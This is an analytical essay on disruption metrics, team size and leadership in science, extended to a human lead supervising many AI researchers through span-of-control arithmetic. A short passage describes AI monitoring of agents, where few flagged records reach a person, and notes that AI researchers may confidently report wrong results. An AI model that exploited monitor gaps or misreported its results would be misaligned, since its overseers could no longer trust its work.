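Lin, Yang and Wu object that 1D calls developmental work disruptive because it gives obscure references the same weight as famous ones. The imaginary paper with one landmark and nine minor references shows how this happens:

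| Compared with | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landmark | 20 | 80 | 100 | −0.30 |
| Each of the nine minor references | 95 | 5 | 5 | +0.86 |
| All ten together (D) | 20 | 80 | 145 | −0.24 |

One score of −0.30 and nine of +0.86 average about +0.74. Although four in five of the papers that cite this paper also cite the landmark, it still scores as highly disruptive on 1D.

A reference can give a negative score only if more than half of the papers citing the focal paper also cite that reference. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the focal paper cannot meet this condition. Citations are very unequally distributed, so most reference lists contain a few highly cited works and many rarely cited ones. Lin, Yang and Wu show mathematically that 1D tends towards +1 as more rarely cited works are added to a list and the focal paper's own citations stay the same.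 Real lists are far too short to reach that limit, but the data in their paper show 1D rising with list length among papers with the same number of authors. Huang and Xie acknowledge that 1D rises across much of the range of list lengths, and say that 1D removes the mechanical penalty for long lists but not every association with reference count.

Lin, Yang and Wu's main example is the Davis paper on the sodium condensate. Scored only against its most-cited reference, Anderson and colleagues' paper on the rubidium condensate, it gets −0.59. It gets +0.96 against a little-cited paper on an optical trap and +0.89 against one on a magnetic trap. Its D is −0.55, almost the same as its score against the rubidium paper alone, whereas its 1D is +0.61. The choice between D and 1D is partly a choice about whether a paper's score should reflect its most famous predecessor or its typical one.

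The same pattern holds across their Nobel sample, where 106 of the 107 papers with a negative D have a positive 1D. When they ignored D's sign and used only its size, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. Part of 1D's advantage on the prize lists therefore comes from no longer giving low scores to important papers that develop earlier work. 1D's sensitivity to fame could explain the remaining gap between 0.89 and 0.97.

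Weighting the references might be a compromise. Huang and Xie define a second version of 1D that weights each reference by its number of citations, though their published results all use the unweighted version. For the imaginary paper, the weighted version gives about +0.11, which is much closer to zero but still positive. If larger teams still tended to score higher under the weighted version, the objection about obscure references would be much weaker.

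Lin, Yang and Wu also tested the team-size effect directly, on 9.4 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2015. They compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to fall in the bottom 5% for D, especially if they had ten or more authors. Comparing papers this way controls for list length better than randomly deleting references, and the result shows that long reference lists can't explain all of the difference.

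The bottom 5% of disruption scores contains the most developmental papers, so the result means that large teams produce strongly developmental work more often. It doesn't establish that small teams produce highly disruptive work more often, because larger teams could be overrepresented at both extremes, as Nobel papers are. Testing that claim requires comparing the share of each team size's papers in the top 5% at equal reference counts. Citations may also have affected the result, since they weren't equal in this comparison. Well-cited papers reach the extremes more easily because a paper with a balance of −0.5 scores −0.05 if it attracts a tenth of the relevant citing papers and −0.2 if it attracts four tenths.

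The two October preprints also disagree about how D varies with reference count. Huang and Xie find that D falls steeply as reference count rises, while Lin, Yang and Wu find no consistent trend among papers with the same number of authors. Both used OpenAlex, but Lin, Yang and Wu included only journal articles. Huang and Xie also included other kinds of publication, in which short reference lists may be more common or less complete. Running both calculations on the same papers, separately for short and long lists, could settle the disagreement.

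### Faulty records and other measures

Incomplete records distort D most for papers with short reference lists. A paper with no recorded references has no B and no R, so it scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) examined such records because an earlier study by Park, Leahey and Funk had reported that science was becoming less disruptive. They found that most of the documents behind these records did cite other work. The decline appeared even with randomised citations, as long as the faulty records stayed in the data.

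The faulty records are most common in early decades, when more papers had a single author, so they could also inflate the scores of solo papers. But they can't explain the whole team-size effect. D still falls with team size in Huang and Xie's sample, which excludes reference lists with fewer than five entries, and it falls slightly in Leibel and Bornmann's sample, which contains only complete reference lists.

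Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, defend their finding of a decline using a dataset that Holst and colleagues had themselves recommended. *Nature* published the critique in 2026 under a more cautious title, in which the artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. It also published a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). That argument is about change over time. For team size, it is mainly a reason to distrust comparisons that include papers with very short reference lists.

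Measures that don't rely on a paper's immediate citations could avoid some of these problems. Petersen counted new combinations of the subject keywords attached to biomedical articles and found that the rate of innovation had held steady. But this count is closer to a measure of novelty than of disruption.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, use the whole citation network instead. They train a model on random paths through the network, much as language models learn from sentences. The model gives each paper two lists of numbers, one describing the work it builds on and the other describing the work that builds on it. The further apart the two lists are, the more disruptive the paper is rated. A single missing or added citation hardly changes the score, and papers rarely tie.

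Kim and colleagues compared their measure with D on 302 Nobel papers and 278 milestone papers in physics. With citation count held constant, a rise of ten percentile points on their measure was associated with 34% higher odds of being a Nobel paper, while a rise in D did not significantly improve the odds. When they shuffled the citations but kept each paper's numbers of references and citations, most Nobel papers kept nearly the same rank on D. D's moderate success on the Nobel list may therefore come more from those numbers than from displacement. Comparing teams of different sizes on their measure would be a useful check on both D and 1D. However, Kim and colleagues also used prizes to validate their measure, so it has the same difficulty separating disruption from importance.

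Kim and colleagues also found a flaw in D that affects the Nobel examples. Suppose two groups make the same discovery independently, and 100 later papers cite both of them and nothing earlier. If neither paper cites the other, each has a D of 1. If one adds a citation to the other, its D drops to −1, because all 100 later papers now cite both it and one of its references. The ten papers on which D and their own measure disagreed most all reported either a simultaneous discovery or a single discovery spread over two papers.

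Some of the 107 Nobel papers with a negative D may therefore belong to pairs rather than develop earlier work. Even the Davis paper's classification is arguable. It cites the rubidium paper, and the leaders of the two groups shared the Nobel Prize. A physicist could describe the sodium experiment as an extension of the rubidium one, as Lin, Yang and Wu do, or as a second route to the same discovery. 1D misclassifies the paper if the experiment was an extension, and D misclassifies it if the experiment was a second route.

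## Who leads and who supports inside a team

The number of authors on a paper doesn't show whether one of them directed the rest. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, measure this with the L ratio, the share of a paper's authors who play leading roles. The ratio runs from 1/*n*, when one of *n* authors leads, to 1, when all do. A team of ten led by one professor has a ratio of 0.1. Teams with a low ratio are called "tall" and those with a high ratio "flat", and the dividing line is usually 0.5.

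### From contribution statements to 16 million papers

Some journals print a statement of what each author did. Xu and colleagues collected 89,575 of these statements from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*, about two thirds of them from *PLOS ONE*. They took the 25 most common activities and grouped those that the same author tended to report together. The seven activities they call leading are conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. Another twelve, such as collecting, performing and analysing, are direct support, and the remaining six, such as providing, discussing and editing, are indirect support. The L ratio, which is the share of a team's members who lead, averaged about 0.4.

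Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict who led. Lead authors were 10% to 20% more likely than average to be the first or corresponding author and to supply the paper's references and topics. They also differed from supporting authors in career length, citations, and numbers of earlier papers and topics. The network's precision and recall were both about 0.79, so roughly one in five of its labels was wrong and it missed about one in five of the authors it should have found. The predicted L ratio correlated with the reported one at 0.66. Xu and colleagues then applied the model to 16,397,750 papers with two or more authors published between 1950 and 2015.

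A correlation of 0.66 means that the prediction accounts for about 44% of the variation in reported ratios. Some of that comes from team size, one of the model's inputs, because larger teams tend to be taller. The prediction is probably less accurate among teams of the same size. The model was trained on papers published since 2003, so applying it to papers from the 1950s assumes that a first author or a long publication record meant the same thing then.

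### What tall and flat teams produce

L ratios vary a good deal among teams of the same size, so Xu and colleagues could separate hierarchy from size. Flatter teams were more likely to write novel papers, defined as the top 10% for linking topics that rarely appear together. This measure compares keywords, but its correlation with the older measure, based on pairs of journals, is about 0.75. Flatter teams also scored lower on the development index, which is D reversed, so their papers were more disruptive.

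Authors in leading roles published more on tall teams, while those in supporting roles published more on flat ones. Papers from tall teams received more citations within ten years, but papers from flat teams received more after twenty years.

Only the result on development uses D, so the doubts about the index affect no other result. The controls that Xu and colleagues name include team size, grants and career age, but not reference count. The results on novelty, productivity and citations avoid this problem, but the network predicted the roles in most of the papers behind them. This matters most for productivity, because the network relied partly on how many earlier papers each author had to tell leads from supporters. It would therefore tend to classify a team with one prolific author and several beginners as tall. The lead's productivity could then be mistaken for an effect of the tall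 structure.

Xu and colleagues also compared papers by the same scientist and found that, on teams of the same size, a scientist was more likely to write a disruptive paper when the team was flat. This analysis covers scientists with at least two papers and also adjusts for field, according to *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022), a companion note on their methods.

As with team size, the kind of project could still determine both how a team is structured and how disruptive its work is, so the comparison doesn't show that flattening a team would make its work more disruptive. For papers where team members' roles were predicted, moving to a flatter team may also mean little more than working with people who have similar records.

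Xu and colleagues write that "the causality of these patterns remains unclear", although their title says that flat teams drive innovation. They suggest that a team could become more innovative by giving junior scientists leading roles, without hiring or firing anyone. That would work only if team structure is at least partly a cause of innovation.

### When more authors conceive the study

*Do more heads imply better performance?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 141,550 papers from 2007 to 2015 in the PLOS journals, which asked authors to report who did each of five standard tasks. The study was published in *Information Processing & Management* in 2024 and posted online in June 2026. Zhao and colleagues count as thought leaders only the people listed under "conceived and designed the experiments", and divide their number by the size of the team. The average team had seven authors,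 and the average share of thought leaders was 0.54.

Teams with a larger share of thought leaders were less disruptive. With team size, reference count, field, year and other characteristics held constant, a paper whose authors were all thought leaders ranked 5.6 percentile points lower in disruption than one with none. The model predicts that a ten-author paper conceived by all ten would rank about five points below one conceived by a single author, the same drop it predicts from adding 14 authors. But these effects are small. The whole model explained less than 5% of the variation in disruption rank, and the share of thought leaders contributed only about 0.2 percentage points of that.

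Zhao and colleagues also matched teams with high and low shares that were alike in size, reference count, field, year, gender mix, international membership, and the experience of their thought leaders:

| Shares of thought leaders compared | Matched teams on each side | Difference in disruption rank (percentile points) | Difference in citations over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 with 0.5 or below | 35,063 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
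| Above 0.6 with 0.4 or below | 21,287 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Above 0.7 with 0.3 or below | 10,462 | −3.9 | +0.8 |
| Above 0.8 with 0.2 or below | 4,186 | −5.1 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Above 0.9 with 0.1 or below | 234 | −4.1 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) |

The gap in disruption between the two groups of teams widens as their shares of thought leaders diverge, until too few teams remain to tell whether the trend continues. We would expect this pattern if the share of thought leaders affected disruption, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may still differ in unobserved ways.

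Citations followed an inverted U as the share of authors who had conceived the study rose, peaking at 70%. More than a quarter of the teams lay beyond the peak, so the bend isn't an artefact of a few extreme cases. But on the fitted curve, citations rise by about 8% as the share goes from 0 to 70%, then fall by only about 1% as it goes from 70% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that citations fall because too many thought leaders compete for status, but a 1% loss seems too small to need that explanation.

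### Why leading and conceiving give opposite answers

Xu and colleagues found that flat teams produced more disruptive work and received fewer early citations, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that they produced less disruptive work and, up to a point, received more early citations. *Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement over disruption to differing definitions of leadership. The L ratio counts as leaders people who supervise, coordinate, interpret or write, as well as those who conceive the study.

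Suppose a team has six authors. One has the idea and designs the experiment, and all six interpret the results and write the paper. The team is flat by the L ratio, which is 1 because everyone did something on the leading list, but tall by the share of thought leaders, which is only 1/6. Both studies suggest that its paper would be relatively disruptive. Their results are compatible if disruptive papers tend to come from teams in which one or two people have the idea and many help interpret the results and write the paper. Testing this would require including both shares in one regression on the same papers, which neither study did.

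"Writing" also covers different kinds of work. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, traced who wrote what in 730,914 papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system whose users often define their own shorthand commands. If a command in a joint paper had already appeared in one author's earlier work, they credited that author with the passage. First authors' commands appeared disproportionately in technical sections such as the methods and results, and last authors' in the introduction and discussion. A student who drafted the methods and a professor who framed the argument would both count as leads if the contribution statement said that they "wrote the paper".

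This method is a useful check because it doesn't depend on what authors say about themselves. Where Yang and colleagues could compare its results with authors' own reports, 88% of the people it identified as writers had reported writing, but it missed 31% of those who had. The evidence from editing histories is much weaker, because it covers only two papers and the correlation of 0.50 could be due to chance. The method may also undercount junior authors, who have had less time to accumulate commands of their own.

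The definition may not be the whole explanation. Three quarters of Zhao and colleagues' papers are in clinical medicine and biomedical research, whereas the 16 million papers in the other study cover science as a whole. Zhao and colleagues also compared different people's papers rather than following the same scientists from team to team. Finally, they excluded papers in which every author took part in every task. These teams are the flattest, so if they tend to write disruptive papers, excluding them would make flat teams look less disruptive than they are.

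### Newcomers and famous co-authors

Other researchers have studied hierarchy through authors' experience or reputation, which are easier to measure than who had the idea. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, analysed 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020 and counted the first-time authors on each. Papers with a larger share of beginners tended to rank higher on disruption. The correlation was only 0.11, but it was positive in all eight decades and all 19 disciplines. It was strongest in large teams, and large teams with many beginners were nearly as disruptive as small teams with many beginners.

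Kamal and Baten checked this result with the journal-pair measure of novelty, which doesn't use D, and beginner-heavy teams again scored higher. These teams also cited less popular work, though not older work. These findings are some evidence that the pattern isn't only an artefact of D. But both measures rely on the same bibliographic records, which can contain errors. If a database splits one scientist's papers between two identities, the scientist will look like a beginner on the first paper under the second identity. Papers with poor records may also have incomplete reference lists, which raise D.

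A team's share of beginners doesn't show who led it. Four students and their professor have a beginner share of 0.8 however they divide the decisions. Disruption was highest when all the authors were beginners, and teams that included beginners were more disruptive when their colleagues were early-career rather than senior. Both findings fit the idea that teams of equals are more disruptive, but they could also be effects of youth.

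Zhang, Bi and Zhou (2026), in *The golden cage of science*, compared the h-indices of first and last authors on 5.3 million papers. Average D was highest, at about 0.013, when the two were similar. It fell to about −0.002 as the last author's lead in h-index grew, while the typical number of citations rose from about 10 to 38. The pattern held for teams of every size, and even two-author papers lost their usual advantage in disruption when the gap was wide. When the gap was near zero, large teams could be about as disruptive as small ones.

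Most of this pattern seems to come from how eminent each author is, not from the gap between them. A simple model that added the separate effects of the first and last authors' h-indices reproduced about 81% of the variation in the disruption pattern. When both authors were in the top 5% for h-index, their papers had a negative average D even without a large gap. However, papers with a gap of more than five points were less disruptive than the model predicted. Zhang, Bi and Zhou tried several variants of D, but the checks they describe don't hold reference count constant.

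One of their comparisons bears more directly on what a lead does. When an eminent scientist and an obscure one wrote a paper together, its disruption rank was about 4% better if the eminent one was first author, who usually does the research. They infer that senior scientists may spot opportunities by working hands-on that they would miss if they only set directions. That's a reasonable guess, but senior people who still do their own experiments may differ in other ways from those who don't.

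*Don't follow the leader* (Kelty, Baten and colleagues, 2023) examined the influence of leading scientists beyond their own teams, without using D. It used the text of about 250,000 physics abstracts to measure how often a paper combined terms that no earlier paper had combined. Superstars, defined as the 303 physicists in the top 0.1% by h-index, introduced about ten times as many new combinations as other physicists. People who often worked with them or cited them published more and received more citations, but their papers were no more innovative than average and were more similar to one another.

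### Hierarchy across countries and over time

Liu and colleagues applied the L ratio to 150,817 papers with contribution statements in *PNAS* and seven PLOS journals, from the 15 countries that publish the most. In China, 45.0% of the papers came from tall teams, compared with 39.7% in South Korea, 36.2% in Japan and 19.9% in the United States. Larger teams in East Asia explain little of the difference. The average L ratio in the three East Asian countries was 0.197 lower than elsewhere, and 0.166 lower among teams of the same size.

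Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why some countries have more tall teams, culture and funding. Countries that score higher on the Power Distance Index, a survey-based measure of how far people accept unequal power, had more tall teams. However, the comparison covers 15 countries, and much of the pattern depends on three neighbours that differ from the rest in many ways. The funding explanation is weaker than it looks because Liu and colleagues measure a country's funding pattern by the share of tall teams among papers that its main basic-science agency funded. A country with many tall teams will usually also have many among its funded papers, so this variable could predict hierarchy even if the agency had no influence on it.

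Liu and colleagues found that teams became flatter in every country between 2009 and 2016, though more slowly in East Asia. Xu and colleagues found that the share of tall, or hierarchical, teams rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. These findings could both be true if hierarchy grew for decades and then eased after 2009. But the studies also differ greatly on how common tall teams are. Liu and colleagues classed only 20.6% of papers outside East Asia as tall, compared with Xu and colleagues' 70% in 2015.

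Part of the difference is that Xu and colleagues predicted most of their ratios with a model that used team size as an input, so the growth of teams since 1950 would by itself have raised the predicted share of tall teams. Authors may also have become more willing to list themselves under conceiving or writing, which would make teams look flatter in contribution statements even if nothing else had changed.

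The two groups must also have counted leads differently, though both use the same seven leading activities. Liu and colleagues count anyone who reported at least one of them. By that rule, half the papers outside East Asia have an L ratio above 0.75, and the average must be above 0.5. Xu and colleagues report an average of only 0.43 for *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 for *PNAS*. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.54 for conceiving alone is also higher than 0.43, even though anyone who conceived a study did at least one of the seven activities. L ratios from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

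### One person and twenty AI researchers

Suppose one person directs twenty AI researchers. The L ratio depends on which tasks the AI researchers do:

| Division of work | L ratio | Share who conceived the study |
|---|---|---|
| The person conceives, interprets and writes; the AI researchers run experiments and analyse data | 1/21 (0.05) | 1/21 (0.05) |
| The person conceives and designs the study; each AI researcher runs part of it, interprets the result and writes it up | 1 | 1/21 (0.05) |
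| The person and five AI researchers conceive, interpret and write; the rest run experiments | 6/21 (0.29) | 6/21 (0.29) |
| All 21 conceive and design studies | 1 | 1 |

The second row may be common in practice. An AI researcher asked to test a hypothesis will usually write a report that interprets the results, and interpreting and writing both count as leading. The team would then be perfectly flat by the L ratio even if the AI researchers had no say in choosing the question.

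By analogy with human teams, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the team in the last row would be more disruptive than the one in the first row, while Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it would be less disruptive. Until that conflict is resolved, neither study can support a forecast about disruption in AI teams.

The ratio also changes with how the person divides up the work. If one AI researcher did all twenty jobs in sequence and the person alone led, the ratio would be 1/2 instead of 1/21, even though the person would have made the same decisions. Twenty copies of one model with the same instructions might also propose nearly the same hypothesis, so a team could have a ratio of 1 and essentially one idea. In a human team, the number of leads is a rough guide to the number of independent points of view.

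Liu and colleagues note that the L ratio measures how concentrated leadership is, but not how large the differences in power are. A person who can discard any of the twenty proposals has nearly all the power, even if each AI researcher made one. A professor may have the same power over a team's choice of project, but students can argue, work on their own ideas in the evenings or leave.

Measures based on experience fail in a different way. They would count an AI researcher with no publications as a beginner, so this team would be 95% beginners. Kamal and Baten suggest that beginners are disruptive because they haven't yet absorbed their field's habits. That explanation wouldn't apply to a model trained on the field's literature, because it has had more exposure to those habits than any student.

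In tall human teams, leads published more and supporters less, and this result carries over only in part to teams of AI researchers. An AI researcher has no career to damage, so publishing less may not matter for its own sake. But if supporters in tall teams publish less because they have fewer chances to pursue their own ideas, a person who keeps the job of coming up with ideas to themselves would lose any ideas the AI researchers might have had.

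## How much output one human lead can get from many AI researchers

Whichever jobs the AI researchers do, the person who leads them has a limited number of hours in the week. The evidence on human supervisors therefore suggests an argument against very large AI teams:

1. The human lead supplies something that AI researchers need and can't supply themselves, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking and which results to trust.
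2. The lead has a fixed amount of it, so each AI researcher gets less as the team grows.
3. Each AI researcher therefore produces less as the team grows.

The argument is plausible, but "less" could mean 5% less or 95% less, and a small loss would hardly matter if AI researchers were cheap. The size of the loss depends on how much help an AI researcher needs and on what happens to its work when it doesn't get that help.

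### What AI researchers still need from people

Most of the evidence that AI researchers need human leads comes from AI companies reporting on themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks when a person directs it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

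That last figure is hard to interpret. An intervention might be a one-line reply or an afternoon of debugging, and OpenAI doesn't report how long they took. The count also leaves out failed tasks, which took up people's time too. On the other hand, some of the interventions may have been unnecessary.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates its own AI research on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as AI doing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. About two thirds of the work still involved close human direction, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic made these ratings from its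 own records, but if the trend is roughly right, the need for close direction is shrinking over a matter of months.

The person's expertise also seems to matter. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the planning decisions, and the agent did more work per instruction for people with more expertise. Experts may bring tasks that suit an agent better, so this doesn't prove that their expertise caused the difference.

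METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So for now, the human lead supplies something scarce.

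### Why a lower average needn't matter

Output per member fell as British labs grew, but on the straight line that Cook and colleagues fitted, it fell only because the PI's own ten papers counted for less in a larger group. Each added member still brought 1.9 papers. Suppose that line held for AI researchers, and that each one cost 1% as much as the PI:

| AI researchers | Papers in five years | Papers per head | Total cost (PI = 1) | Papers per unit of money |
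|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 29.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 26 |
| 30 | 67.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 52 |
| 100 | 200.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,910.1 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 174 |

A PI with 100 AI researchers produces four fifths fewer papers per head than a PI working alone, but each paper costs about a tenth as much. A PI who kept the team small to keep papers per head high would therefore pay much more per paper.

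The table illustrates why the average is a poor guide, but it isn't a forecast. The largest lab in the data had 31 people, so the last two rows are far outside the observed range. Nobody knows whether an AI researcher would add 1.9 papers in five years, fifty, or no useful ones.

The 1% figure is also optimistic at current prices. OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices it charges customers, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. The mean must be at least about $940, since a tenth of the researchers used $7,000 or more and another four tenths used $600 or more. The research organisation got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each eight-hour day of human work, so an eight-hour day of agent work cost at least about $300.

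If a lead costs $2,000 a day, an AI researcher at about $300 a day costs 15% as much. That is not far below 19%, the point at which an extra member stops raising the number of papers per unit of money on the British line. At that price, a lead with 100 AI researchers would get only about a quarter more papers per unit of money than a lead working alone. But OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its customers' prices, and a day of agent work may achieve more or less than a student's day. The tenfold saving depends on AI researchers becoming much cheaper or more productive than these figures suggest.

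The line also doesn't account for the PI's time. A PI who works 40 hours a week could give each of 30 members at most 80 minutes, and each member of an average lab more than six hours, yet the line predicts the same 1.9 papers for a member of either lab. Postdocs may have made up the difference, but the line can't continue forever if each member needs even a few minutes of one person's time each week.

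### How many AI researchers one lead can help

As in human labs, what a growing team dilutes most is the lead's help with particular results. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this kind of limit in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Each problem passed up costs that person time, even if they turn out not to know the answer. Let *h* be the time the lead spends on one such problem, as a share of the time a worker takes to work through one problem, and let *p* be the share of problems that workers pass up. While each of *n* workers gets through one problem, the lead receives *n* × *p* problems and spends *n* × *p* × *h* of the available time on them. The lead has run out of time when this reaches 1, so the largest possible span is

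n = 1 / (h × p)

Suppose the lead works 40 hours a week and each AI researcher produces two results in that time. The lead then has 20 hours per round of results. If a tenth of the results need three hours of the lead's help, *h* is 3/20, or 0.15, and the span is 1/(0.15 × 0.1), or about 66. If half of the results need that much help, the span is about 13. The same calculation with other values gives:

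| Share of results that need help | Span if help takes 30 minutes | Span if help takes three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 13 |
| 10% | 400 | 66 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 666 |

The span depends on what share of research results need help and how long that help takes, and AI companies haven't published either. OpenAI's figure of more than half is the closest substitute for the share, but it covers tasks shorter than most research projects and doesn't measure how long the help takes.

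Counting AI researchers can also mislead. If each one kept the same hourly pace but worked all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, it would produce about eight results a week, and the lead could help only about 16 AI researchers instead of 66. The lead would get 133 results a week in both cases, because the lead's hours limit the number of results. How many AI researchers it takes to produce them depends on each one's weekly output.

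Garicano's formula also leaves out the time a lead spends on results that need no help. The lead still has to set each task and read the result. If that takes 15 minutes per result, the span falls from 66 to 36 in the 10% case and from 13 to 11 in the 50% case. Even if AI researchers never needed help, the lead couldn't direct more than 80 of them. To direct more, the lead would have to leave some results unread.

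Anthropic runs far more agents than one person could lead at any of these spans. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports, from the company's own figures, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. If one person led them all for 40 hours a week, each agent would get less than five seconds a week. If a thousand people shared them, each would get 80 minutes. On the assumptions above, 30,000 AI researchers would need about 450 leads if a tenth of results needed help, and about 2,250 if half did. Some of the company's agents probably run for only a few minutes on a small job, so 30,000 agents may be equivalent to far fewer than 30,000 AI researchers in this calculation.

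### Results that nobody checks

When a team outgrows its lead's span, the extra AI researchers don't all become useless. In Garicano's model, they still solve the problems that they know how to solve. If a tenth of results need three hours of help and the lead has no time left, an extra AI researcher produces 1.8 good results a week instead of two. Here is the output of teams of several sizes, if problems that get no help simply fail:

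| AI researchers | Good results a week if 10% need help | Per AI researcher | Good results a week if 50% need help | Per AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 132 | 2.0 | 79 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 193 | 1.9 | 113 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,813 | 1.8 | 1,013 | 1.0 |

Output per AI researcher falls when the team grows, as the argument against large teams predicts, but never by more than the share of results that need help. If that share is 10%, a lead with a thousand AI researchers gets at least 900 times what one would produce. The argument is therefore much weaker than it first appears, provided the lead can tell which results are good.

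In Garicano's model, workers recognize the problems they can't solve and pass up exactly those. This condition matters because an AI researcher may instead report a wrong result with full confidence. The share of results it passes up then looks low and the span looks large, but some of the results that the lead never sees are wrong. If a thousand AI researchers produced 2,000 results a week and a tenth were flawed, 200 bad results would be mixed in with 1,800 good ones. Reading all of them for 15 minutes each would take 500 hours.

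AI reviewers could do much of that reading. If they caught 90% of the 200 bad results, 20 would remain among about 1,800, which many leads would accept. But reviewers built on the same model as the researchers may miss the same errors. If they caught only half, 100 would remain. A lead who spent the whole week reading a random sample of 160 approved results would find about two bad ones if the reviewers had caught 90%, and about eight if they had caught half. That is enough to estimate how reliable the reviewers are, but not to find the rest of the bad results.

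Anthropic's safety monitoring already uses a chain like this, with human review as the last step. Raj reports that automated systems flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, which may be easier to recognise than bad science, and Anthropic's figures don't include how many cases the monitors missed.

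AI can also take over some of the help that researchers get from people. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours where several of its teams helped researchers with experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Its researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. OpenAI attributes this to agents that troubleshoot well. In terms of Garicano's model, a smaller share of problems now reaches a human expert, at least when everyone can see whether the fix worked.

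### A company where AI outran its reviewers

Software engineering has the best data on what happens when AI output grows faster than human attention. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double the pull requests they merged per person within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, so the developers had become something like leads.

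Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the average change grew larger. Part of that rise was common to everyone at the company, so He and colleagues prefer a smaller estimate of AI's effect, a 1.46-fold increase. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and comparing adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted it gave weaker effects. He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for the industry, since the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code, where the gains were largest.

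The supply of reviewers grew much more slowly than the work:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern if each person had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and it is the most direct support for the second step of the argument. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

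Output nevertheless kept rising. The company merged a similar share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Lenient review alone would also keep the merge rate high.

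Mistakes may be harder to notice in research than in software. When a program doesn't run or fails its tests, whoever wrote it, human or AI, can see that something is wrong, but an experiment with a bad control can produce a clean result that nobody questions for years. An organisation that could safely cut human review of its code might therefore not be able to do the same for its research.

The study also gives a rough measure of how much output grows when AI work increases but the number of people stays the same. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 a month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Taken at face value, that is an elasticity of about 0.18, far below the 0.57 for British labs. But as with the PI's ten papers, much of this output would have been produced anyway. If each developer would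 still have written 21 pull requests without AI, the additional ones grew nearly fivefold, from about five to about 23, which gives an elasticity of about 0.5. Some developers were still using another tool in July 2025, so total AI use grew less than twentyfold and the true returns were probably higher. The added changes were also larger, and a pull request isn't a paper, so the comparison with British labs is loose.

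*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, who felt pressure to review faster and reported that the size and number of AI-written changes led to shallow or missed reviews. They also found code harder to review when its author couldn't explain the intention behind it. In the formula, this difficulty raises *h*, the time each problem takes, so a lead who knows little about what an AI researcher was trying to do will have a smaller span than one who followed the work. But the developers also saw repeated mistakes less often than before.

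### From one person's speed to a company's

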